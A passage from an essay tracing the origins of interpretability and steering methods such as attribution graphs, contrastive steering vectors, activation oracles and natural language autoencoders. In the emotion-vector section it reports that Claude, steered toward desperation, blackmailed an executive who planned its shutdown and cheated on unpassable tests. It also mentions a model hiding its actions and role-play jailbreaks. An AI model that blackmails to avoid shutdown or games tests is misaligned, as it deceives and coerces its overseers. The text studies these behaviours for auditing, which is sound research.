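Lin (2025) reports in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that users generated almost 5,000 graphs in the first two weeks. By August the total was just over 7,000, so the pace had slowed considerably.

Other groups wrote their own versions. EleutherAI released a separate library called Attribute, and the startup Goodfire built one for internal use. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* revisited a task Hanna had studied in 2023, in which GPT-2 small completes a range of years with a later year. The transcoder features made sense but did not quite match Hanna's circuit. Many responded only to a narrow range of years, and one promoted even numbers after odd ones, which does not help the model find a larger number.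 Sparse training may favour such narrow features, so the graph may partly reflect the tool rather than the model.

### The joint review of August 2025

In August, 18 researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research published a shared assessment, *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic staff had spent a lot of time helping the others implement the method. Four teams then divided the work of training and comparing eleven kinds of transcoder (Lin, 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*).

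The Dallas result also held in a much weaker model, Gemma 2 2B, which activated Texas features on the way to "Austin" and also used a shortcut. When Lin suppressed the Texas features, the model answered "Albany", the capital of New York.

The teams compared designs mainly by replacement score, the share of influence on the output that the graph traces back to the prompt instead of to error nodes. On GPT-2, cross-layer transcoders generally beat ordinary ones, even with the same number of parameters, but not by a large margin. Ordinary transcoders are therefore a useful option for groups that lack the resources for the cross-layer kind.

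EleutherAI's skip transcoders imitated each layer more accurately but did not score better on GPT-2, perhaps because the direct path also passes on errors from earlier layers. They helped somewhat on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Training the transcoders to preserve the model's predictions cut the divergence from the original predictions from 0.33 to 0.20, but it also lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705. DeepMind later used this kind of training for part of Gemma Scope 2.

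Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic had found that training went significantly worse unless they shuffled the activations from different texts. Fully shuffling the activations for a billion tokens from a small Llama model requires more than 130 terabytes of storage. But the review found that skipping the shuffle barely affected the final result, although training was less stable. EleutherAI's training code skips it and computes activations during training, which suits groups with only a few GPUs.

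### Who maintains circuit-tracer now

Decode Research now maintains the *circuit-tracer* library, which was announced as officially part of the organisation in the library's February 2026 release notes. Hanna has continued to work on it, and other contributors have added features. One lets users trace back from the difference between two possible answers, which helps explain why the model chose one over the other, something the original graphs did badly.

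In January 2026 the library gained support for the transcoders in Gemma Scope 2. Some of the graphs for Google's Gemma 3 models use skip transcoders, so DeepMind appears to have adopted EleutherAI's design despite the review's lukewarm verdict. A bug fix the same month corrected graphs made with skip transcoders. The code had ignored the direct path, so the older graphs overstated the error and made the transcoders look worse than they were.

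Version 0.5.0, released in April, added support for TopK transcoders, including those that Meta researchers had trained for Llama 3 8B Instruct. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is a package published from a third party's copy of the code. Its list of models also includes OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B and versions of Gemma 3 with up to 27 billion parameters.

### Unexplained error

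Error nodes have no inputs, so a path that reaches one stops there. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Haiku left about 22% of the MLP outputs' variation unexplained. In one test, a user asked for malicious software in scrambled spelling and Haiku refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so Ameisen and colleagues could not tell what triggered the refusal. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because the inputs an auditor cares about are often strange, and a transcoder is likely to be worst on text unlike its training data.

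Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but with diminishing returns. They also tend to split concepts into narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

### Missing attention

Freezing attention makes the mathematics simple, but the graph then can't explain why the model attended to a particular word. For example, when a multiple-choice question asks when the Second World War ended and 1945 is option B, Haiku answers "B". The graph attributes this to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but leaves out the interesting part, which is how the model identified 1945 as correct. Older methods could explain some simple cases of this kind, so Ameisen and colleagues call their method something of a regression in this respect.

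The research group OpenMOSS has also built a replacement for attention. Its sparse attention units appear in the graph next to the transcoder features, and each comes with a list of the feature pairs that made one token attend to another. Lin and colleagues added these graphs to Neuronpedia in April 2026, but only for Qwen3 1.7B, a small open model.

### One prompt at a time

An attribution graph can show how a model adds 36 and 59, but not how it adds in general. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers on a kind of helix and add them by trigonometry. Graphs of the same task show separate features for combinations such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". Both accounts may be partly right, but according to the joint review, transcoders can split a geometric structure into pieces that no longer reveal it.

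This is awkward, because Dunefsky and colleagues proposed transcoders precisely to get connections that hold for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues could calculate those connections but mostly found them hard to understand. With millions of features sharing one residual stream, many pairs have large weights between them although they are never active together. One remedy is to rescale the weight $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ by how often they occur together:

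$$V'_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]} \, V_{ij}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many texts. If the two features are never active together, the result is zero. This removes much of the noise, but it also removes any case where one feature reliably switches another off. One important example is in Haiku, where familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. The team found these features only by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

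Arora and Wu's *ADAG*, a library from the nonprofit Transluce, traces circuits across a whole dataset instead of a single prompt. It uses the model's own neurons, so researchers don't have to train a transcoder or worry that it imitates the model inaccurately. The drawback is that a single neuron often mixes several meanings. ADAG also groups neurons that behave alike and writes a description of each group, which Anthropic's researchers did by hand. Its viewer is adapted from the one in Decode Research's circuit-tracer.

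## How much do the labs' steering methods owe to outside research?

Anthropic's researchers were steering a model when they suppressed the Dallas features to test their attribution graph. Anthropic can choose the steering direction in two ways. It can take a feature from a dictionary, a method that grew mostly out of its own research. Or it can subtract the average activations for one set of texts from those for a contrasting set, a method its papers credit to people who mostly worked elsewhere.

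### The basic recipe

A researcher who wants more cheerful answers collects cheerful prompts and gloomy ones, runs the model on both sets and averages the activations at one layer. The difference between the two averages is the steering vector $v$. While the model writes, the researcher adds a multiple of it to each activation $h$:

$$v = \bar{a}_{+} - \bar{a}_{-}, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

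Suppose activations have two dimensions, the cheerful average is (2, 1) and the gloomy one is (0, 1). Subtracting the gloomy average from the cheerful one gives the vector (2, 0). Adding half of it ($\alpha = 0.5$) moves an activation of (0.5, 1) to (1.5, 1). The second number stays the same because it is the same in both averages. A negative $\alpha$ makes the model gloomier.

Averaging over many prompts tends to cancel accidental differences in topic or wording, but not differences that run through the whole set. For example, if all the cheerful prompts are about holidays, the vector will also push the model to talk about holidays.

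### The outside papers of 2023

People had long steered image generators by adding vectors, such as one for smiles. In 2022 Subramani and colleagues found steering vectors for language models, but needed a new round of gradient descent for each one. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced activation addition, which finds the vector by subtraction instead. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations on a new prompt. The model then continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". A single pair of prompts was enough, as it later was for the vector that suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

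A vector for weddings worked best at layer 6 of GPT-2 XL, where it raised the rate at which the model mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%. Most of the group were independent or worked at nonprofits and universities, although the 2024 version of the paper lists one member at Anthropic.

Li, Patel and colleagues at Harvard steered models towards true answers in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023). They trained a linear probe on each attention head's output, picked the heads that best separated true answers from false ones (48 in their main experiments), and shifted only those heads' outputs. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, an open model. Turner and colleagues describe the Harvard method as similar to theirs but independently developed, so contrast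 steering would probably have arrived in 2023 even if one of the two groups had not worked on it.

The Harvard group also found that the best direction for detecting something differs from the best one for changing it. LLaMA 7B scored 30.5% without steering, 34.8% when steered along the probe's direction, and 42.3% when steered along the difference between the two averages.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) found a more extreme case of this in *Representation Engineering*, when they looked for a direction that tracks how desirable a situation is. Logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, gave the most accurate detector, but steering with the resulting direction had little or no effect. The researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and at Carnegie Mellon and several other institutions.

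"Representation Engineering" uses its title as the name for the wider field, which covers both reading concepts from activations and controlling them. One of the paper's methods runs each input under two opposing instructions, such as to be honest and to be dishonest, and steers with the difference in activations for that input. This worked much better than a fixed vector but needs extra computation every time the model runs. The paper therefore also describes small trained changes to the weights that have a similar effect without the extra computation. Steering models toward honesty raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by up to 18.1 percentage points.

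They also steered with emotions two and a half years before Anthropic published on the subject. They collected over 1,200 short scenarios that evoke six emotions without naming them and extracted a vector for each emotion. Llama 2 Chat 13B normally refused all of their harmful requests. Adding the happiness vector made it comply with all of them, but it still refused them all with the sadness vector.

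Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, object that activation addition does not work consistently across behaviours and prompts. They use hundreds of prompt pairs instead of one. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer letter that matches the behaviour and the other with the letter that matches its opposite. They average the difference in activations at the answer letter across all pairs, then add this average at every position after the user's prompt. Alexander Turner co-wrote both this paper and the earlier one, so it is better read as a revision than as an attack.

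The new version was more reliable, but not for every behavior. In Llama 2 13B, answers that show a survival instinct had an average probability of 0.35 without steering. Adding the vector raised this to 0.63, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.28. For sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, the average was 0.63 without steering, and both adding the vector (0.60) and subtracting it (0.56) lowered it slightly.

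This paper was only partly outside work. Its 2024 version lists three of the six authors at Anthropic and acknowledges the MATS programme, and most of its questions come from a dataset Anthropic had published. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request.

### Steering with dictionary features

A sparse autoencoder learns its features without any contrasting prompts, and the researcher then looks for one with a suitable meaning. To set feature $i$ to a chosen strength $c$, the researcher adds the missing amount along the feature's direction $d_i$:

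$$h \leftarrow h + (c - f_i)\, d_i$$

If the feature's current strength $f_i$ is 1 and the target is 10, this adds nine times the direction.

In "Scaling Monosemanticity" (May 2024), Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet by setting a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its normal maximum, and the model described itself as the bridge. Anthropic then let the public talk to this version for a day under the name Golden Gate Claude, and it brought up the bridge in answer to almost anything. This is probably the best-known example of steering, but the setting was so far outside the feature's normal range that the result is little guide to what a smaller change would do.

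Anthropic tested gentler steering in October 2024, using features related to social bias. Within a moderate range of strengths, steering changed the model's answers without much harm to its abilities. However, steering some features also changed kinds of bias unrelated to their labels.

Dictionary steering is best classed as parallel work. Anthropic steered a tiny model by activating single features in its first paper on dictionary learning, in October 2023, two months after Turner and colleagues' paper. A dictionary's decoder already contains the directions to add, so steering with it is an obvious next step, and Anthropic probably didn't need the contrast papers to think of it.

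### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues automated the contrast method in 2025 with persona vectors. The researcher supplies only the name and description of a trait, such as sycophancy. A language model then writes instructions that call for the trait, instructions that call for its opposite, and questions likely to bring out the trait. The target model answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and another model checks which answers show the trait. The vector is the average activation for answers that show the trait minus the average for answers that don't.

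Researchers monitor a trait by measuring how far new activations extend along its vector. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) credit Chen's group with using this method to detect changes in behaviour that further training caused, and with proposing to steer a model during training to prevent them.

Researchers can use the same measurement to screen data before training on it. If the model's own answers to a set of questions average 1 along the sycophancy vector and the answers in a new dataset average 3, training on that dataset would probably make the model more sycophantic. Researchers can also look for the individual examples with the largest gaps. Chen's group reported that such gaps predicted how a model's character changed after training.

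This was fellowship work at Anthropic. Arditi, who had led the research on refusal, and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic were among the authors. The work shares an author with the earlier contrast methods, so the resemblance is unlikely to be a coincidence, and credited descent is the natural grade. By April 2026, Anthropic's paper on emotions listed Chen as a co-author affiliated with the company.

### The Assistant axis

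Lu and colleagues used a similar procedure to find what distinguishes a chatbot's default character from others. They had three open models play 275 roles, such as reviewer and ghost. For each role, a model answered 240 questions under each of five sets of instructions, giving 1,200 answers. They averaged the activations for each role, then averaged those results across all the roles. Subtracting this overall average from the average for the default character gives the Assistant axis.

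They then measured where models were on this axis during conversations with simulated users. Models stayed close to the default when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. In a separate test on Qwen 3 32B, the model's position after one turn correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often it gave harmful answers in the next. The type of role also mattered, as models playing a "demon" gave more harmful answers than those playing an "angel", though both roles were about equally far from the default.

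To keep a model close to its default, Lu and colleagues introduced activation capping, which intervenes only when an activation falls below a threshold $\tau$ on the axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\langle h, v \rangle$ is how far $h$ extends along it. With $v = (1, 0)$ and $\tau = 1$, an activation of (0.5, 1) moves to (1, 1) and one of (1.5, 1) stays where it is, whereas ordinary steering would have moved both.

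Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that use role-play to get around a model's safety training, without lowering scores on four tests of ability. Lu and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and thresholds and reported the best one, so the figure may be somewhat optimistic. They also note that none of the models they tested was a frontier model.

The paper on capping credits outside research by Turner, Panickssery and Arditi, stating that capping "adapts this prior steering work". However, the ideas again reached the lab through a fellowship, since the research ran under MATS and Anthropic's own programme.

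### Emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, are all at Anthropic and studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, in which a character feels that emotion. They averaged the activations over each story, starting at the 50th token, when the emotion should be apparent. If $\bar{a}_e$ is the average for emotion $e$, its vector is

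$$v_e = \bar{a}_e - \frac{1}{171} \sum_{e'} \bar{a}_{e'}$$

The researchers used all the emotions together as the contrast, so they didn't have to decide what the opposite of an emotion like "nostalgic" would be. Finally, they removed from each vector the directions that account for half the variation in emotionally neutral text.

The researchers tested the vectors in a scenario where the model, acting as a company's assistant, learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Steering towards "desperate" led the model to blackmail the executive in 72% of runs, and steering towards "calm" reduced blackmail to zero. Both used a strength of only 0.05, as a fraction of the typical size of an activation. The researchers also set programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. As they increased the strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to 0.1, the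 model went from cheating in about 5% of runs to about 70%.

The paper's related-work section cites steering with contrasting prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", Panickssery's larger datasets, and Arditi's refusal direction. The paper, in its own words, "applies similar methods to emotion vectors". It also credits Zou and colleagues with a brief earlier study of emotions. Its grade is credited descent. Anthropic's own staff ran this project, unlike the persona work.

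Researchers outside the labs were already studying emotions in language models. *From Rational Answers to Emotional Resonance* (2025) added emotion vectors at every layer of a model. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) used dictionary features to steer Gemma 2 and Llama 3 towards chosen emotions. In *Do LLMs “Feel”?* (2025), Wang, Zhang and colleagues looked for the circuits behind emotional expression, work that Sofroniew and colleagues single out for its mechanistic depth. Anthropic added to this work by covering far more emotions and showing their effect on blackmail and cheating in a model it was selling.

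The outside papers gave Anthropic a way to get a direction for almost any concept from a set of prompts, using little compute, and two years of evidence about which versions of the method work. Anthropic could have collected that evidence itself, probably within months, had it seen a reason to. It already knew from its own dictionaries in 2023 that steering works, but a dictionary for a large model takes a lot of compute to train and may not contain the feature a researcher wants.

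### How reliable is steering?

Strong steering makes models worse at other things. Panickssery and colleagues limited their multipliers because larger ones degraded the text. In the Harvard experiments, stronger steering towards truth made the model answer "I have no comment" more often, which is truthful but unhelpful. Capping partly addresses this problem because it leaves most activations unchanged. Plain prompting beat steering on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, which raised broader doubts about steering.

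The side effects of steering can be hard to foresee. The "calm" vector that stopped Claude's blackmail also made it more sycophantic, and subtracting that vector made the model harsher. Stronger steering can also produce less of a behaviour. Blackmail peaked at a low strength of the "angry" vector and then declined, because a very angry Claude told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage.

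Controls suggest that a steering vector's effect depends on its direction and not only on its size. A random direction raised LLaMA 7B's score in the Harvard tests by only 0.7 points. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) extracted emotion vectors from images and compared them with random vectors of equal length. The emotion vectors made the matching emotion more likely and the others less likely on average, but the random vectors did not produce this pattern.

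It is harder to show that a vector is labeled correctly. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that Anthropic's emotion vectors may track situations rather than emotions. Desperate people in stories are also running out of options, so a vector made from those stories could represent either the desperation or the lack of options. Steering with the vector would work as long as the two occur together, but a monitor built on it could miss dangerous situations that people don't usually describe in emotional terms.

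Peiris, who works at Cambridge, points to an oddity in Anthropic's results. Steering Claude towards "desperate" or away from "calm" made it cheat more, but its text showed no sign of desperation in the first case and was frantic in the second. Sofroniew and colleagues instead read the first result as evidence that an emotion vector can affect behaviour without showing in the text. They acknowledge that details of the stories may have partly confounded the vectors. The oddity doesn't settle the matter, since people can also act out of desperation while sounding composed.

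Peiris proposes a better test, which is to apply the emotion vectors to episodes Anthropic recorded of Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, hiding what it had done. Anthropic had published an analysis of those episodes that used dictionary features but not emotion vectors. If the emotion vector readings stay flat while the features for concealment are active, the vectors are missing something important. Anthropic could run this test easily and may already have the results, but outsiders cannot run it.

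Dictionary features have a similar problem. In May 2026 Anthropic described two features that both seemed to mean "green" and were both active when the model answered that grass is green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", and suppressing the other did nothing. The second was mainly about the numerical codes for green in software, which the researchers discovered only by looking at the later features it influences.

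They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which could change the model's answer to a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. A perfect score was 0, and guessing would average 0.5. With the usual descriptions, which list the texts that activate a feature and the words it promotes, Claude scored 0.446. Adding the later features improved the score to 0.355, which is still poor.

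The same thing happened with features for desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Several looked relevant to the blackmail scenario, but only one led the model to blackmail anyone when used for steering. An auditor who had picked one of the others by its label could have concluded that desperation has no effect on blackmail.

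## Who developed the methods that describe activations in plain language?

The features for "green" and "desperate" were hard to label because someone had to work out their meaning from examples. Since 2024, researchers have also tried having a language model describe activations. They put an activation into the model's input in place of a word and ask the model what the activation contains. This is possible because an activation is a list of numbers as long as a token's embedding. Universities, a nonprofit and Google Research developed the early versions, and Anthropic staff helped with the later ones.

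### Asking an untrained model

*SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) came from researchers at Columbia, Mila and McGill. They gave Llama 2 70B Chat a prompt asking it to summarise a message, with five placeholder tokens in place of the message. At layer 3 they replaced the placeholders' activations with the one they wanted to interpret, and the model then wrote its summary as usual. When asked which of two states an object in a text game was in, the model answered correctly 60–80% of the time, about as often as a linear probe trained on 100 examples.

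A model also tends to continue a sentence with whatever sounds plausible. If the description is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may contain only "Mount Everest". Chen and colleagues therefore compare each word's probability with and without the activation. After "Mount Everest", the model would probably write "is a popular tourist attraction" either way, so those words get a low score.

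Two months earlier, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) had published a more general version, *Patchscopes*. They worked at Tel Aviv University and Google Research, which is separate from Google DeepMind. In their framework, the researcher chooses the prompt, the position, the layer and even a different model to read the activation. Ordinary activation patching is a special case, for which they cite Vig, Meng and others. *SelfIE* describes *Patchscopes* as concurrent work.

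Patchscopes can show how a model's reading of a name changes from layer to layer. For the last word of "Alexander the Great", the descriptions moved from Great Britain to the Great Depression and finally to Alexander. The method needed no training data, but it significantly beat probes on six of twelve tasks and was comparable on five others. On questions that need two steps of reasoning, patching raised accuracy from 20% to 50%.

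The drawback is that a model not trained for this task has never received a middle-layer activation in its input. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) used this kind of patching on a small Qwen model to recover the topics of scientific documents, and 100 of 500 descriptions became repetitive text.

### Training a model to answer questions

Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley published LatentQA in 2024. It trains the model to describe activations in plain language. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes LatentQA's training data as sets of an activation, a question and an answer. The activations come from conversations in which the model has been given an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. A question might be "What is the assistant's tone?", and the answer comes from the instruction. A commercial language model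 writes the instructions and questions, so people don't have to label the data.

Steinhardt also worked on a 2025 project at the nonprofit Transluce that trained a similar decoder to describe what a model's activations represent about its user. Both decoders generalised only to cases close to their training data, such as user attributes that were not in that data.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, set out to train a decoder that could answer almost any question. They used about a million examples of three kinds:

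- LatentQA's own dataset of questions about instructions.
- Seven classification tasks rewritten as yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive.
- Predicting up to 20 tokens just before or after the ones the activations came from, for which any text will do.

They add the activation $v$ to the placeholder's activation $h$, after scaling it to the same length:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

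If $h$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, and $v$ is (0, 20), the result is (3, 9). The result is the same if $v$ is (0, 0.2), so the oracle can accept activations of very different sizes. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took 10 hours on one H100 chip, which a university group can easily afford.

The main result is that the oracles generalised to models that had changed since the oracles were trained. For example, Karvonen and colleagues applied them to models trained to hint at a secret word without writing it. The oracles matched or beat the best other method on three of four auditing tests.

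Adam Karvonen did this work in the MATS fellowship. Four of the eleven authors were at Anthropic, including Samuel Marks, one of the two supervisors, and Anthropic's researchers ran the experiments on Claude Haiku 3.5. The paper is therefore closest to fellowship work. In the paper's words, it also "directly builds on" LatentQA, and it uses LatentQA's dataset, so it applies outside data directly to a Claude model.

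### Does the oracle read the activation or guess the text?

An oracle can answer correctly by reconstructing the text near the activation and reasoning from that text. This is called text inversion, and it would make the oracle fairly useless to an auditor who already has the text.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) introduced a way to test whether a decoder can get information from a model's activations that isn't in the input text. The researcher trains a model on facts about invented people, then gives it only a name, such as "My name is Maria Silva", and asks the decoder for that person's favourite food. LatentQA decoders barely beat chance. Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the test, on which oracles for open models averaged about 14%, against 5% without training, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. So the oracles do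 get something from the activations, although most of their answers were wrong. The test may explain some of the errors, because the models themselves were close to chance when asked about the same facts in yes-or-no form.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes of the released Qwen3 oracles to text inversion. The oracles' answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and when the researchers pushed for specifics, their answers were confident but made up. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), including Karvonen and Neel Nanda, changed the training in four ways, which made the oracles much more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

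### Anthropic's natural language autoencoder

Another limitation of oracles is that researchers can only train them on questions whose answers they know. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA), which avoids this. Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a short English text instead of a list of features.

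It has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes an activation $h$ in place of a token and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor, a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from, reads only the description and produces an activation. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

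Here AR is the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

This loss doesn't require the description to be readable. Two unmodified copies of the model also train badly, because the verbalizer has never received such an activation as input and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with a supervised warm start. They cut off texts at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the cut. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

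The next stage trains the verbalizer with reinforcement learning, because gradients can't pass back through a choice of words. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reward for each is the negative of its reconstruction error. If three descriptions have errors of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, training makes the verbalizer more likely to write the first and less likely to write the third. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style it learned in the warm start, and the penalty and warm start together keep the descriptions readable. In early runs without a warm start, the text sometimes became garbled even as the FVE rose.

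The final autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached a fraction of variance explained of 0.6 to 0.8. Training and running these autoencoders takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 chip-hours. Each activation then needs a description of about 500 tokens, so it is impractical to describe the activations at every token of a long transcript.

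In return, an auditor doesn't have to know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that a question can also suggest its own answer. In oracles they trained, rewording a question could raise or lower the score by 10%.

### Steering with an edited description

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, a researcher can change a description and get a steering vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally rhymes with "rabbit". The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted:

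$$\Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{original}}), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

This is the contrast method from the previous section, with two descriptions in place of two sets of prompts. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the line most often ended in "mouse" or "house", but the steering succeeded only about half the time. Some endings were odd, such as "a mouse in a house of a cat".

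The vector may only have made the word "mouse" more likely, regardless of what the model had planned. A second experiment partly rules this out. The system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always answered with an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced more odd answers than a random vector did, even though the edit mentioned no particular number. However, the set-up was fragile, and the result did not replicate on the public version of the model.

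Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about the reward. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) prefer a weaker reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit and the model reacts as it would to a prompt with the same content. Their caution about the word "belief" seems right to me, but the result still shows that the reconstructor's directions affect behaviour in the way we would expect from the text.

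### Who had the idea?

Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the method as a member of Anthropic's fellowship programme, and a larger team at Anthropic then scaled it up to Claude. Sviatoslav Chalnev independently developed a closely related method, "Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles", and posted it in March 2026, two months before Anthropic's paper. Both methods pair a verbalizer with a reconstructor, start with supervised training and continue with reinforcement learning under a similar penalty. They differ mainly in the warm start. According to Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chalnev used LatentQA-style questions and token prediction where Anthropic used Claude's guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge Chalnev's work and write that they learned of it while preparing their paper.

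The idea is older than both. In 2023 Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, proposed a similar design called a Consistency Lens. Roger later advised the Anthropic project.

Credited descent is the better grade for the verbalizer alone. Anthropic's paper cites SelfIE, Patchscopes, LatentQA and Transluce's work, and its three lead authors had all worked on activation oracles. In a side experiment, they also fine-tuned the Opus 4.6 verbalizer on LatentQA's data to make it answer questions, which is another direct use of outside data. Outside researchers had shown that a model can learn to read activations. But an autoencoder had been proposed in 2023 and Chalnev had a version in March 2026, so Anthropic would probably have had some form of autoencoder even if any one of these papers had not existed.

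Outside researchers are now extending the method. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues at the University of Southern Denmark described in plain language how each model's activations changed when it learned to hide a secret word. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models.

### Confabulation

NLA descriptions often contain false claims, which researchers call confabulations. Lek and colleagues give an example from a Qwen model, where the text was "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The description was right that the text was about someone's real full name, but it gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

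Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern in Opus 4.6. Claims about the theme of a text were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and even false claims were usually related to the text. True claims were also more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

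For this reason, they read descriptions for themes, give more weight to claims that recur over several tokens, and look for confirmation from an independent method, such as attribution graphs or a search of the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that false claims about the model's reasoning are harder to verify than false claims about the text, which are easy to catch. Auditors mostly want to know about the reasoning, and it is unknown whether the same pattern holds there.

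More training doesn't seem to reduce false claims. Their rate stayed roughly flat in Anthropic's runs. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, the rate rose as reconstruction improved. The text failed to support, or contradicted, more than 75% of the claims made by the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, since a correct description of a rhyme the model is planning would also count as unsupported.

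Šekrst and Geld argue that the training objective itself is the problem, because a description can identify an activation without describing it correctly. If a verbalizer wrote "cat" for every activation about dogs and "dog" for every one about cats, the reconstructor would learn the swap and rebuild both perfectly. Anthropic tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes barely affected reconstruction, but the tests would not detect such a swap. The steering experiments are better evidence against it, because if the words were swapped, the researchers could not have turned a rabbit into a mouse by writing "mouse".

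Lek and colleagues, who are mostly at Swiss universities, propose a different reward. Suppose an activation can point left, right, up or down, and a description correctly narrows it to left or right. The average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four, so the description doesn't improve the reconstructor's single best guess, and the verbalizer gets no reward for a true and useful statement. Their Flow-NLA also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to clean up. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the description rules out up, so the verbalizer is rewarded. On three open models, this cut the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78–84% to 61–73%, while the descriptions kept about the same amount of useful information.

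## What happens after a lab releases its tools?

Lek and colleagues could test and change Anthropic's autoencoder because Anthropic had published the method along with four trained examples. A release like this gives outsiders something they may not be able to build themselves, and the lab may get improvements back. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope and Anthropic's Jacobian lens are useful test cases because the first took a lot of resources to make and the second took few.

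### Gemma Scope

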